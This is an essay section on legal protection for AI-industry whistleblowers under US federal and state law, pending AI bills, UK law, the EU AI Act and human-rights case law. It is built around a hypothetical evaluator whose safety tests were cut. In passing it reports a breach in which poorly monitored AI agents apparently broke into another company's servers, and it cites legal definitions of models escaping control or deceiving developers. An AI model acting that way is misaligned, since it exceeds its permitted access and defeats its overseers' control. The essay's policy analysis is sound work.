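John White, a civilian education official at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, objected in the early 1990s to new standards for colleges that taught on Air Force bases. He thought the standards were so burdensome that they would do more harm than good. The Air Force moved him to another job, and he claimed that it had punished him for disclosing gross mismanagement.

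In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which then heard nearly all appeals in federal whistleblower cases, ruled against White. It held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is so serious that it is not "debatable among reasonable people". White had good reasons for his view, but the Air Force could reasonably want stricter standards.

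A complaint about the two-week test would probably fail for the same reason. The evaluator and her manager both have credible estimates of what four more weeks would achieve, so reasonable people can debate the decision. She could meet the *White* standard only if nearly everyone who understood the evidence thought the managers were wrong.

### The police chief and the Parkway

Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols monuments, parks and some roads around Washington. In December 2003 she told The Washington Post that her force had too few officers. She said accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Department of the Interior put her on leave within days and dismissed her the following July, partly because of what she had told the newspaper.

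How to divide a limited number of officers between roads and monuments is a typical policy question. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, used the test from *White* and decided that Chambers's remarks were not protected. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Board had used the wrong test, because the *White* test applies to allegations of gross mismanagement, not to warnings of danger.

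The case returned to the court in 2010. The court judges whether a danger is specific by how likely the harm is and how soon it may occur, and whether it is substantial by how bad the harm would be. An employee has no protection if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions". Chambers's statement about the Parkway met the standard. She had named a road, given the number of officers, and described accidents that were already happening. In January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the Board ordered the department to reinstate her.

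The 2008 ruling is the part of the case most useful to an AI insider. An employee who alleges a danger has to show that she reasonably believed it existed. She does not have to show that her managers' decision was wrong beyond reasonable debate, so she may be protected even if they reasonably believed the danger was tolerable.

### The shortened test under the *Chambers* factors

If the federal standard applied to her company, the evaluator would have a strong case on the nature of the harm, since a $10 billion attack on a power grid would also endanger people in hospitals and on the roads. Her case on timing would be fairly strong too, because an attacker could start using the model the day it was released.

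She would have trouble showing that an attack is likely. For one to happen, the model must have the dangerous ability, somebody must want to use it, and both the company's safeguards and the grid's own defences must fail. She cannot even show that the model has the ability, because her managers cancelled the tests for it. The company's lawyer would call a one-in-two-hundred chance improbable, and her lawyer would reply that likelihood is only one of three factors. The court gave no percentage and no rule for weighing a small chance against a vast loss, so she could not be sure of winning.

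The federal standard suits road accidents better than rare disasters. Road accidents are frequent and can be counted, whereas many of the dangers that worry AI insiders have never occurred. A positive test result would help a great deal, because an evaluator who has watched a model plan and carry out a cyberattack in a test no longer has to guess about its abilities. She remains uncertain only about attackers and safeguards.

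The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were describing a close and fairly specific danger, because the tests were already running. But they would have needed to explain how unmonitored agents threatened health or safety, and not just other people's data. The agents they were worried about later broke into another company's servers, and nobody has reported that anyone was hurt.

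### Private companies with federal contracts

One federal law already applies the standard to some private workers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite section 4712 of title 41, which protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials, or someone at the company responsible for investigating misconduct.

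Several frontier developers sell their models to the government, so this section may protect more AI workers than they realise. The protection is uncertain, however, because Congress wrote the section to safeguard public contracts and grants, and a company could argue that a dispute about a consumer product has nothing to do with its federal work. That argument would be weaker if an agency was due to use the same model.

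### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first law in the state to protect AI workers specifically. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure.

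The California law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

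The evaluator would qualify, and Korbak and Balesni, who worked on OpenAI's investigation of the breach, probably would too. Coxon, who worked on pre-training, probably would not, and neither would an accountant who came across the results of a dangerous test. People outside the safety teams can still use section 1102.5, but only to report a violation of SB 53 or another law.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not cover reports to newspapers or outside evaluators. It was in force when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, but it would not have protected his conversations with METR, even if he had warned METR of a catastrophe.

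The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The evaluator does not have to expect this outcome, since a risk can be material without being likely. But a danger below both thresholds does not qualify, even if it could kill 40 people or do $900 million in damage.

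Under SB 53, an incident also counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This list may not cover the evaluator's fear that the model could help someone attack a power grid. Helping a person counts if the weapon is biological, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a human attacker directs the model at each step, the incident may fall outside the definition, however many people it harms. The evaluator could plausibly argue that a model lacks meaningful oversight if it does nearly all the work after one instruction from a criminal, but she would be risking her job on an argument that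 few courts, if any, have considered.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for warning of danger. The company must update the employee monthly on what it is doing about her report and give summaries to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report implicates. According to Greenberg Traurig, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and her legal fees, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

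The channel improves on an ordinary hotline because the employee learns whether anyone has acted. It still provides much less than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers its staff. An update need not give reasons, and nobody independent of the managers has to examine the disagreement. A quarterly summary could also reach the directors two months after the launch.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, is much more useful to the evaluator. Until 2022 it protected only employees who reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Legislators then amended it to protect employees who report an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

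The section covers current and former employees and many independent contractors, in any industry and any job. An employee may disclose the danger to a supervisor or a public body, object to the dangerous practice, or refuse to take part in it. An evaluator who declined to sign off on the two-week test could therefore claim protection, as could one who reported it. Public bodies include agencies, courts, police, Congress, the state legislature and elected local bodies such as a city council, but not newspapers.

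Before the evaluator goes to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She does not have to do this if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects managers to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. Her managers know about the cancelled tests and have refused to restore them, so she could probably go straight to an agency.

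New York's courts would still have to decide whether the danger was specific enough, and they might well borrow the federal factors. An employee who works in San Francisco also usually cannot rely on New York's law, so two people on the same project could have different rights because one works in the Manhattan office.

New York's frontier model statute, the RAISE Act, has no retaliation section, so employees there depend on section 740. In Illinois, too, general employment rights matter more to AI workers than SB 315, the state's frontier AI law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality. But since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report in good faith a practice they believe poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They may report it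 to a government agency or within the company.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry nationwide.

The bill covers reports of AI-related violations of federal law and reports of a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The standard for federal employees does not include national security. Its addition would help an insider who is worried about spies or military uses rather than an accident.

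A separate provision covers security vulnerabilities, which the bill defines as lapses that could allow someone to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. This provision would have suited Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about OpenAI's model weights especially well, because he would not have had to show that a theft would hurt anybody. He might still have had trouble because he sent the warning to the board. The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor or to someone working for the employer who can deal with misconduct, and a company might argue that an outside director does not work for it.

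An employee may also report to Congress, the attorney general, a regulator or a law enforcement agency. If the company punishes her, she only has to show that her report contributed to its decision. She could recover her job, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for her other losses. No contract, including an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration, could waive these rights.

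Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains this requirement, and that an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic.

Bullock and Arnold somewhat overstate the burden of proof. The bill also protects reasonable beliefs, so an employee could be wrong about the adequacy of the response and still win. But their objection to the defence is sound. In their cyberattack example, a court applying the bill as written would have to consider whether an employee could reasonably call the company's added safeguards inadequate, which may be the same technical question she and her managers disagreed about. Without the added words,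 the court could concentrate on the danger that remained after the safeguards.

One possible justification for the words is that they encourage an employee to find out what the company is already doing before she goes to an agency, and protect managers who have dealt sensibly with a known problem. Congress could achieve this more clearly by copying New York's rule that an employee should normally tell the employer first.

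### People and pressures the bill leaves out

Outside evaluators are the largest group the bill does not cover. A researcher at METR, for example, may test a model under an agreement between METR and the developer without being the developer's employee or contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues add that unpaid academics and invited testers can lose their access or be sued when they find something inconvenient.

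Extending protection to these testers is difficult because a developer can end a testing arrangement for many ordinary reasons, and a law that treated every lost account as retaliation might make companies less willing to admit testers. Gitau and colleagues suggest requiring a written agreement, which would at least identify who had a relationship that the company could abuse.

The bill might also fail to protect an employee's equity. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Equity in a private company is hard to value and hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so a court might consider its loss too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill could settle the question with one sentence naming the loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

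They also want to forbid contracts that discourage reporting, even if no company tries to enforce them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a rule of this kind, Rule 21F-17, and one case under it ended in an $18 million penalty.

The bill has made little progress. The tracking site wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists the latest action as its referral to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging that committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

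In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress almost always passes the defence bill, but the amendment becomes law only if senators adopt it and negotiators from both chambers keep it in the final text.

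### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a much broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It is a discussion draft, released for comment before a bill is introduced. Section 113 would protect AI workers against retaliation, with nearly the same recipients and remedies as Grassley's bill.

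On the natural reading, this section of the draft gives private workers the same protection for warnings of danger that civil servants have. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law, and that definition alone would not protect the evaluator. But the section also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' law, one of which contains the words "substantial and specific danger".

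A company's lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, in which a private worker cannot make a disclosure "under" the borrowed paragraphs because they protect disclosures by federal employees and applicants. That reading would give the cross-reference almost no effect, and judges usually avoid interpretations that make words pointless. Still, a worker's protection should not depend on a cross-reference when one more line in the draft could state it directly.

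The reference may also incorporate the exclusion for lawful policy decisions, which is part of federal law's definition of a disclosure. This should do the evaluator little harm, because the reference would also incorporate the exception for dangers.

The word "lawful" creates a further risk in both this proposal and Grassley's bill. They protect "lawful" acts of disclosure, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials does not cover disclosures that only warn of danger. An evaluator who sent secret test results to an agency to warn of a lawful danger might face the argument that her disclosure was unlawful. A court could reject that argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of protecting such warnings. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every disclosure the new law protects.

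### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as a separate bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes its main requirements as audits and transparency reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) omits the draft's retaliation section and contains no protection for employees who report violations or dangers.

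The omission is odd because the bill would give employees somewhere to report. It directs a new under secretary of commerce to set up a confidential channel through which a developer or "member of the public" could report a critical safety incident. An employee could presumably use it as a member of the public. The official would have to review developers' reports but not hers, and the bill would not stop the company from dismissing her for sending one.

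The channel is also poorly suited to warnings about the future. A critical safety incident is something that has happened, such as a loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights. The two employees who warned of poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had no incident to report. A separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk would be open only to large developers themselves.

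In other respects the FRONTIER Act would make insiders' information more useful, because the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's list of such risks includes help with a "cyber weapon", which SB 53's list lacks, so it fits the evaluator's fear about the power grid much better. The evaluator could tell the one official with the power to stop the launch, but federal law would not protect her job if she did.

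The bill would also require outside organisations to assess whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. This standard resembles the Hand test and depends on the same disputed probability. But an independent organisation would at least have to form a view on that probability, and it would not share the managers' interest in the launch date.

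LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill and, after the Hugging Face breach, to add language on containing models.

### Whether federal law would displace California's protection

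Both House proposals would pre-empt some state laws, so states could no longer enforce them. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption section would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about risks. The section does not mention whistleblowers or retaliation.

California could therefore argue that its ban on retaliation would survive. The areas concern disclosures and reports made "by a developer", whereas SB 53 protects disclosures by an employee, often against the developer's wishes. A rule about whom a company may dismiss is also an employment rule, even if it applies only to AI companies.

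A developer would have a better argument against the internal channel. SB 53 requires the company to tell the reporting employee each month how it is responding to her concern. The bill's definition of transparency includes a developer's disclosure to "any State, member of the public, or other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk. An employee is a person, so a court might find that the monthly update fits this definition.

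Pre-emption could narrow the protection for whistleblowers even if the retaliation ban survived. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules, but employees would find it hard to claim a violation if California could no longer enforce those rules. Employees who reported a danger from a catastrophic risk would still be protected, because that protection does not depend on a violation.

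California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, could restore part of what employees lost. The bill preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, including section 1102.5 and New York's section 740. An employee in California could therefore still rely on section 1102.5 when reporting a violation of the FRONTIER Act, such as a false report or a missing audit.

The June draft would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, a phrase that covers evaluations and the decision to release a model. It is doubtful whether this would include laws against retaliation. If it did, section 113 of the draft would replace the protections employees lost. The FRONTIER Act has no replacement, so employees would lose more if a court misjudged the scope of its pre-emption.

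### How serious a danger should have to be

Supporters of a high threshold worry about complaints over speculative harms. AI researchers can imagine many disasters, and if the law covered all of them, a company might face a protected complaint about every launch. Managers would struggle to discipline an employee who had recently complained, even for unrelated reasons. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion makes it clear to employees and companies that the protection is for exceptional cases.

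The numerical threshold requires an employee to predict how many people an attack might hurt, because she won't observe 50 deaths in a test report. That prediction is at least as uncertain as the likelihood of the attack. A court therefore still has to judge speculative claims, and the threshold adds another disputed estimate.

A high threshold also excludes some of the best-supported warnings. An evaluator with strong evidence that a model would cause 30 deaths would not meet it, while a colleague with much weaker evidence about a pandemic might. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe under the federal standard. The Hugging Face breach was among the most serious accidents any AI company has disclosed, but its known effects were far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

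Under *Chambers*, the federal standard does not protect speculative warnings about harm that would occur only under improbable conditions. Lowering the threshold from a catastrophe to a substantial danger would therefore help people who warn of moderate, likely harms more than those who warn of unlikely disasters. Legislators who mainly want to hear about disasters could specify that a small chance of very great harm can be a substantial and specific danger, but none of the proposals includes such a provision.

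Trade secrets are another reason for caution, since an employee may reveal them to support a warning that turns out to be wrong. Legislators can protect these secrets better by limiting who may receive warnings than by protecting only warnings of larger disasters. Whether the feared attack would cause $50 million or $5 billion in losses, an official who keeps test results confidential does the company little damage, while a newspaper or competitor could do a great deal.

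All the state laws and AI bills limit who can receive a protected warning, and none of them protects an employee who goes to the press. This differs greatly from the law whose wording several of them borrow, which protected the statement Chambers made to a newspaper about the Parkway. Grassley's bill would not have protected that interview.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure if other reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. The signers of the Right to Warn letter asked companies for something similar. The case for protecting public disclosure is strongest where no agency has the power or expertise to act. It would be weaker if Congress passed emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act, because an official could then stop a dangerous launch without anyone publishing the model's secrets.

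### The cyberattack example under each law

The table shows how each law and bill would apply to Bullock and Arnold's evaluator, whose company fired her for telling an agency about a model that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The danger is listed separately from the company's false statements about its tests, because those statements could give her a claim under several of these laws even if the danger did not.

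| Law or bill | Is the danger covered? | Is the evaluator covered? | May she go to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, given the test results | No, federal employees only | Yes, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids it |
| Federal contractor law (section 4712) | Probably, but the company may demand a link to its federal work | Only if the company is a federal contractor or subcontractor | No |
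| California, section 1102.5 | No, only violations of law | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 | Only if more than 50 people could be killed or seriously hurt, since the damage is far below $1 billion, and the model could attack without meaningful oversight | Yes, because assessing such risks is her job | No |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | Yes, if she works in New York | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | Yes, if she works in Illinois | No |
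| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment (not enacted) | Yes, if she reasonably thinks the safeguards were an inadequate response | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act draft (not enacted) | Probably, through its reference to the federal employees' law | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | No protection against retaliation | No | No |

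## How British and European law treat disclosures about lawful conduct

Suppose the developer that cut its test from six weeks to two has engineers in London, Paris and Zurich, and one in each office thinks the lawful launch was rushed. They have the same evidence but need different arguments. The London engineer can rely on a reasonable belief that people are in danger. EU law protects the Paris engineer if she can describe the rushed test as a breach of the AI Act. The Zurich engineer is outside the EU and has to rely largely on his human right to free expression.

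### Danger as a separate ground in Britain

Britain passed the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* after a series of scandals and disasters. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) writes that staff had often known of serious irregularities but were afraid to speak. The Act added protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Under section 43B, a worker's disclosure qualifies for protection if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include a breach of a legal obligation and past, present or likely future danger to someone's health or safety.

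These are separate grounds, and the FCA Handbook's *protected disclosure*, a summary by Britain's financial regulator, also lists them separately. The London engineer therefore doesn't have to name a law that her managers broke. Unlike California's SB 53, section 43B covers workers in any job and has no threshold of 50 deaths. Danger to one person is enough, but the disclosure must concern a danger to health, safety or the environment. A warning like Aschenbrenner's, about spies copying model weights, would qualify only if the worker could explain how the theft might hurt somebody.

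The engineer puts the chance of an attack on the power grid at half a percent, so the word "likely" could cause her trouble. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a predicted breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. But the section requires that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be hurt. A driver with worn brakes endangers pedestrians even if he will probably hit none of them. The engineer's employer could reply that almost every product endangers someone in this sense. A tribunal would then have to decide how small a risk still counts as a danger, because the Act gives no figure.

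She also has to disclose information. An email that only calls the launch reckless might not qualify, but one that lists the cancelled tests and explains what they would have checked probably would.

Parliament added the public-interest test in 2013, mainly to exclude private disputes about a worker's own contract. The test is easier to pass than it sounds. In *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), a manager at an estate agency complained that false accounts were reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including him. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that he had reasonably believed his complaint was in the public interest. It told tribunals to consider how many people a matter affects and how seriously, what kind of wrongdoing the worker alleges, and who is responsible. A worker who reasonably believed her disclosure was in the public interest can pass even if the tribunal disagrees.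 A warning about a danger to everyone on a power grid should pass easily.

The same reform removed good faith as a condition of protection, although a tribunal can still reduce the compensation of someone who acted in bad faith. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is a protected disclosure.

### Stricter conditions for telling outsiders

Sections 43C to 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* set out the conditions for each type of recipient, which become stricter the further the recipient is from the employer. The engineer can tell her employer without meeting any further condition. She can also disclose the test schedule to a lawyer while getting legal advice, so she can learn her legal position before telling anyone else.

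The government keeps a list of regulators and other people who may receive reports. To report to one of them, the engineer must reasonably believe that the matter is within the recipient's remit and that her information is substantially true. The list includes members of Parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers to the public from work activities but is not an AI specialist. She would need to check the list before writing to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but does not regulate them. A report to a body that isn't on the list must meet the same conditions as a report to a newspaper.

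Those conditions are much harder to meet. The engineer must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally she must also have raised the matter with her employer or a listed body, or reasonably expect her employer to punish her for doing so. A tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the danger was and what the company had done about any earlier report. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she may skip the earlier steps, but telling that recipient must still be reasonable.

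The engineer whose managers have refused to restore the tests could therefore have a protected route to the press, which none of the American state laws or AI bills provides. She would find it hard to defend publishing test results that could help an attacker. A London counterpart of Tomek Korbak who warned METR about a danger would have to meet the same conditions, since METR would be neither the employer nor, presumably, a listed body. A confidentiality agreement could not stop either of them from making a protected disclosure, because the Act voids any term to the extent that it would prevent one.

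### Breaches that obey the letter of EU law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report "breaches" of EU law in the areas it covers. Article 5 defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. According to the preamble, the second kind may not appear unlawful in formal terms. Suppose a rule applied only to models above a certain size, and a company split one large model into two smaller ones that always worked together. An employee could report this as a breach even if the company had complied with the wording of the rule.

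The EU Directive protects reports of lawful conduct only if the conduct defeats the purpose of a rule, whereas in Britain danger alone is enough. An insider in an industry that the EU had never regulated would therefore have nothing to report under the Directive, however dangerous the product.

According to Better Regulation's *Article 5 Definitions* (2019), the Directive also covers reasonable suspicions about potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". An engineer can therefore report a launch scheduled for the following week if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it.

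Under the Directive, a worker may report a breach to the company or go straight to the authorities. She may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If she sues over a dismissal, the company must prove it had other reasons. She may also lawfully disclose a trade secret if she meets the Directive's conditions and reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach.

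### How careless testing can break the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive's protection to people who report infringements of the Act. This protection took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

Article 55 helps the Paris engineer most. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

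Article 55 doesn't say how long a test must last. But a developer that cancels its only tests for attacks on power grids, and then releases the model, has arguably failed to assess a systemic risk. If so, the rushed test was unlawful. The engineer's managers would reply that two weeks of testing was adequate, and they might be right. She would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to disagree. She could cite the original six-week plan, which shows what the company had thought necessary, and any evidence that rivals run the tests it cancelled.

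British law can protect a worker who warns of danger even if the conduct is lawful, whereas EU law makes some reckless conduct by AI developers illegal. An advantage of the EU's approach is that the European Commission can act on a report by requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This approach would also have suited Aschenbrenner's warning about security, since inadequate security for a model with systemic risk can breach Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

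But this approach is limited to matters within the Act. Systemic risks are large-scale, so a model that endangers only a few people may not qualify. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone who warned of poor monitoring during internal tests, as two OpenAI employees did before the Hugging Face breach, might be told that the Act did not yet apply. The whistleblower could answer that Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, but it is uncertain which argument would succeed.

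The Paris engineer may not need to prove any of this. The Directive sets only a minimum, and French law also protects people who, in good faith and without payment, report a threat to the general interest. That wording could cover a danger that involves no breach.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments published on EUR-Lex do not change Article 87 and keep 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, so the protection for whistleblowers began on schedule. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an employee who thinks such a system falls short of those duties may have no breach to report. The duties on frontier models are in a different chapter and were not postponed.

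Two smaller changes may help insiders. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier models, exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An engineer worried about both a chatbot and the model behind it can therefore usually report both concerns to the AI Office. The preamble also says that codes of practice under the Act do not create a presumption of conformity. A developer may cite its compliance with a code as evidence, but an engineer could still reasonably argue that the developer's testing was inadequate.

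### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office opened a channel for insiders at the end of November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who may use it. Anyone using it must have a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or certain other AI systems. Reports can be in any official EU language and can include documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can stay anonymous both when they report and when they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

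Outsiders have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves. Companies that have built a product on another developer's model, for example, can use it if they believe the developer has broken its duties, including those in Article 55.

The channel for insiders opened eight months before Article 87 took effect, so people could report to the AI Office before the Act protected them. A smaller mismatch remains, because the Commission invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations" but the Directive protects only reports of breaches. An insider who reports a harmful practice that neither breaks an EU rule nor defeats its purpose may be using the channel properly and still have no protection under the Directive. Anonymity helps, but less if only a few people knew about the cancelled tests.

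Employees outside the EU can also use the channel, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, but their protection, if any, depends on where they work. An engineer in San Francisco who reported only a breach of the Act would have a weak claim under California's section 1102.5, which covers only breaches of American law.

### Raphaël Halet and the tax returns

The Zurich engineer's best argument comes from a tax case at the European Court of Human Rights, *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which prepared tax returns for multinational companies and obtained advance rulings on how much tax they would pay. Halet said he coordinated a five-person team that was central to this work. The government described him as an administrative employee who scanned returns and sent them to clients. The Court accepted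 that the tax practices were legal in Luxembourg.

In 2012 a French television programme revealed some of the rulings, which another PwC employee had copied. Halet then offered the journalist more documents. That autumn he handed over fourteen tax returns and two covering letters, choosing the companies because they were well known. The programme used some of the documents in 2013. A year later an international group of journalists put all sixteen documents online as part of the "Luxleaks" revelations.

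PwC identified Halet and dismissed him. A criminal court convicted him of theft and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences, and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a fine of €1,000. The Luxembourg Court of Appeal removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. It accepted that he had acted in good faith and that the practices could be called alarming. But it thought his documents had added nothing essential or new to a debate already under way, so the harm to PwC outweighed the public's interest in them. A colleague had supplied the first documents, and the same court acquitted that colleague of handing them over.

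Halet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2021), a chamber of seven judges ruled against him, finding that Luxembourg's courts had struck a fair balance. *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg* (Voorhoof, 2023) reports that the ruling caused "significant alarm" among groups that protect whistleblowers. In February 2023 the Court's seventeen-member Grand Chamber decided for Halet by twelve votes to five and awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs. The legal battle had by then lasted more than ten years (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, 2023, *Halet v Luxembourg*).

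### The six *Guja* criteria

The Grand Chamber used six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja had lost his job at the Moldovan prosecutor's office after giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The table shows what the European Court of Human Rights decided on each criterion in Halet's case and how each might apply to the rushed launch.

| Criterion | Halet's tax returns | The rushed launch |
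|---|---|---|
| Other channels | He could go to the media, because PwC's lawful business was itself the problem | Managers or the board could restore the tests, so the engineer should normally ask them first |
| Public interest | The returns helped people understand how multinationals reduce their tax | Strong if the launch was reckless, weaker if it was debatable |
| Authenticity | Nobody disputed the documents | He should check the schedule and the list of tests, but may be honestly mistaken |
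| Harm from the disclosure | Real harm to PwC, its clients and professional secrecy, but less weighty than the public interest | Lost trade secrets, and any help to attackers |
| Good faith | He sought neither profit nor revenge | A grudge or a financial motive would count against him |
| Severity of the punishment | Even a €1,000 fine was disproportionate | The Court regards dismissal without notice as the heaviest penalty in employment law |

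The Court usually expects employees to try internal channels first. It made an exception for Halet because he could not have persuaded PwC to stop doing what its clients paid it to do. The exception fits an insider who objects to a company's whole business, such as Zoë Hitzig, who opposed advertisements in ChatGPT. It fits the engineer less well, because his managers could run four more weeks of tests without changing the business.

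### How much the public interest weighs

The Grand Chamber distinguished three kinds of information. The public interest in disclosure is normally greatest when the information concerns unlawful acts, smaller when the acts are lawful but "reprehensible", and smallest when people disagree about whether there is any harm to the public interest. The Court described this last kind mainly in terms of public authorities, but added that companies' conduct can sometimes be of public interest too.

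The ranking is not rigid. The Court held that information about reprehensible or controversial conduct can also be particularly important, and cited *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), where a nurse had reported staff shortages at a home for elderly people. A complaint that an AI developer allowed too few weeks for testing is similar, because in both cases the insider alleges that managers spent too little on protecting people who cannot check for themselves.

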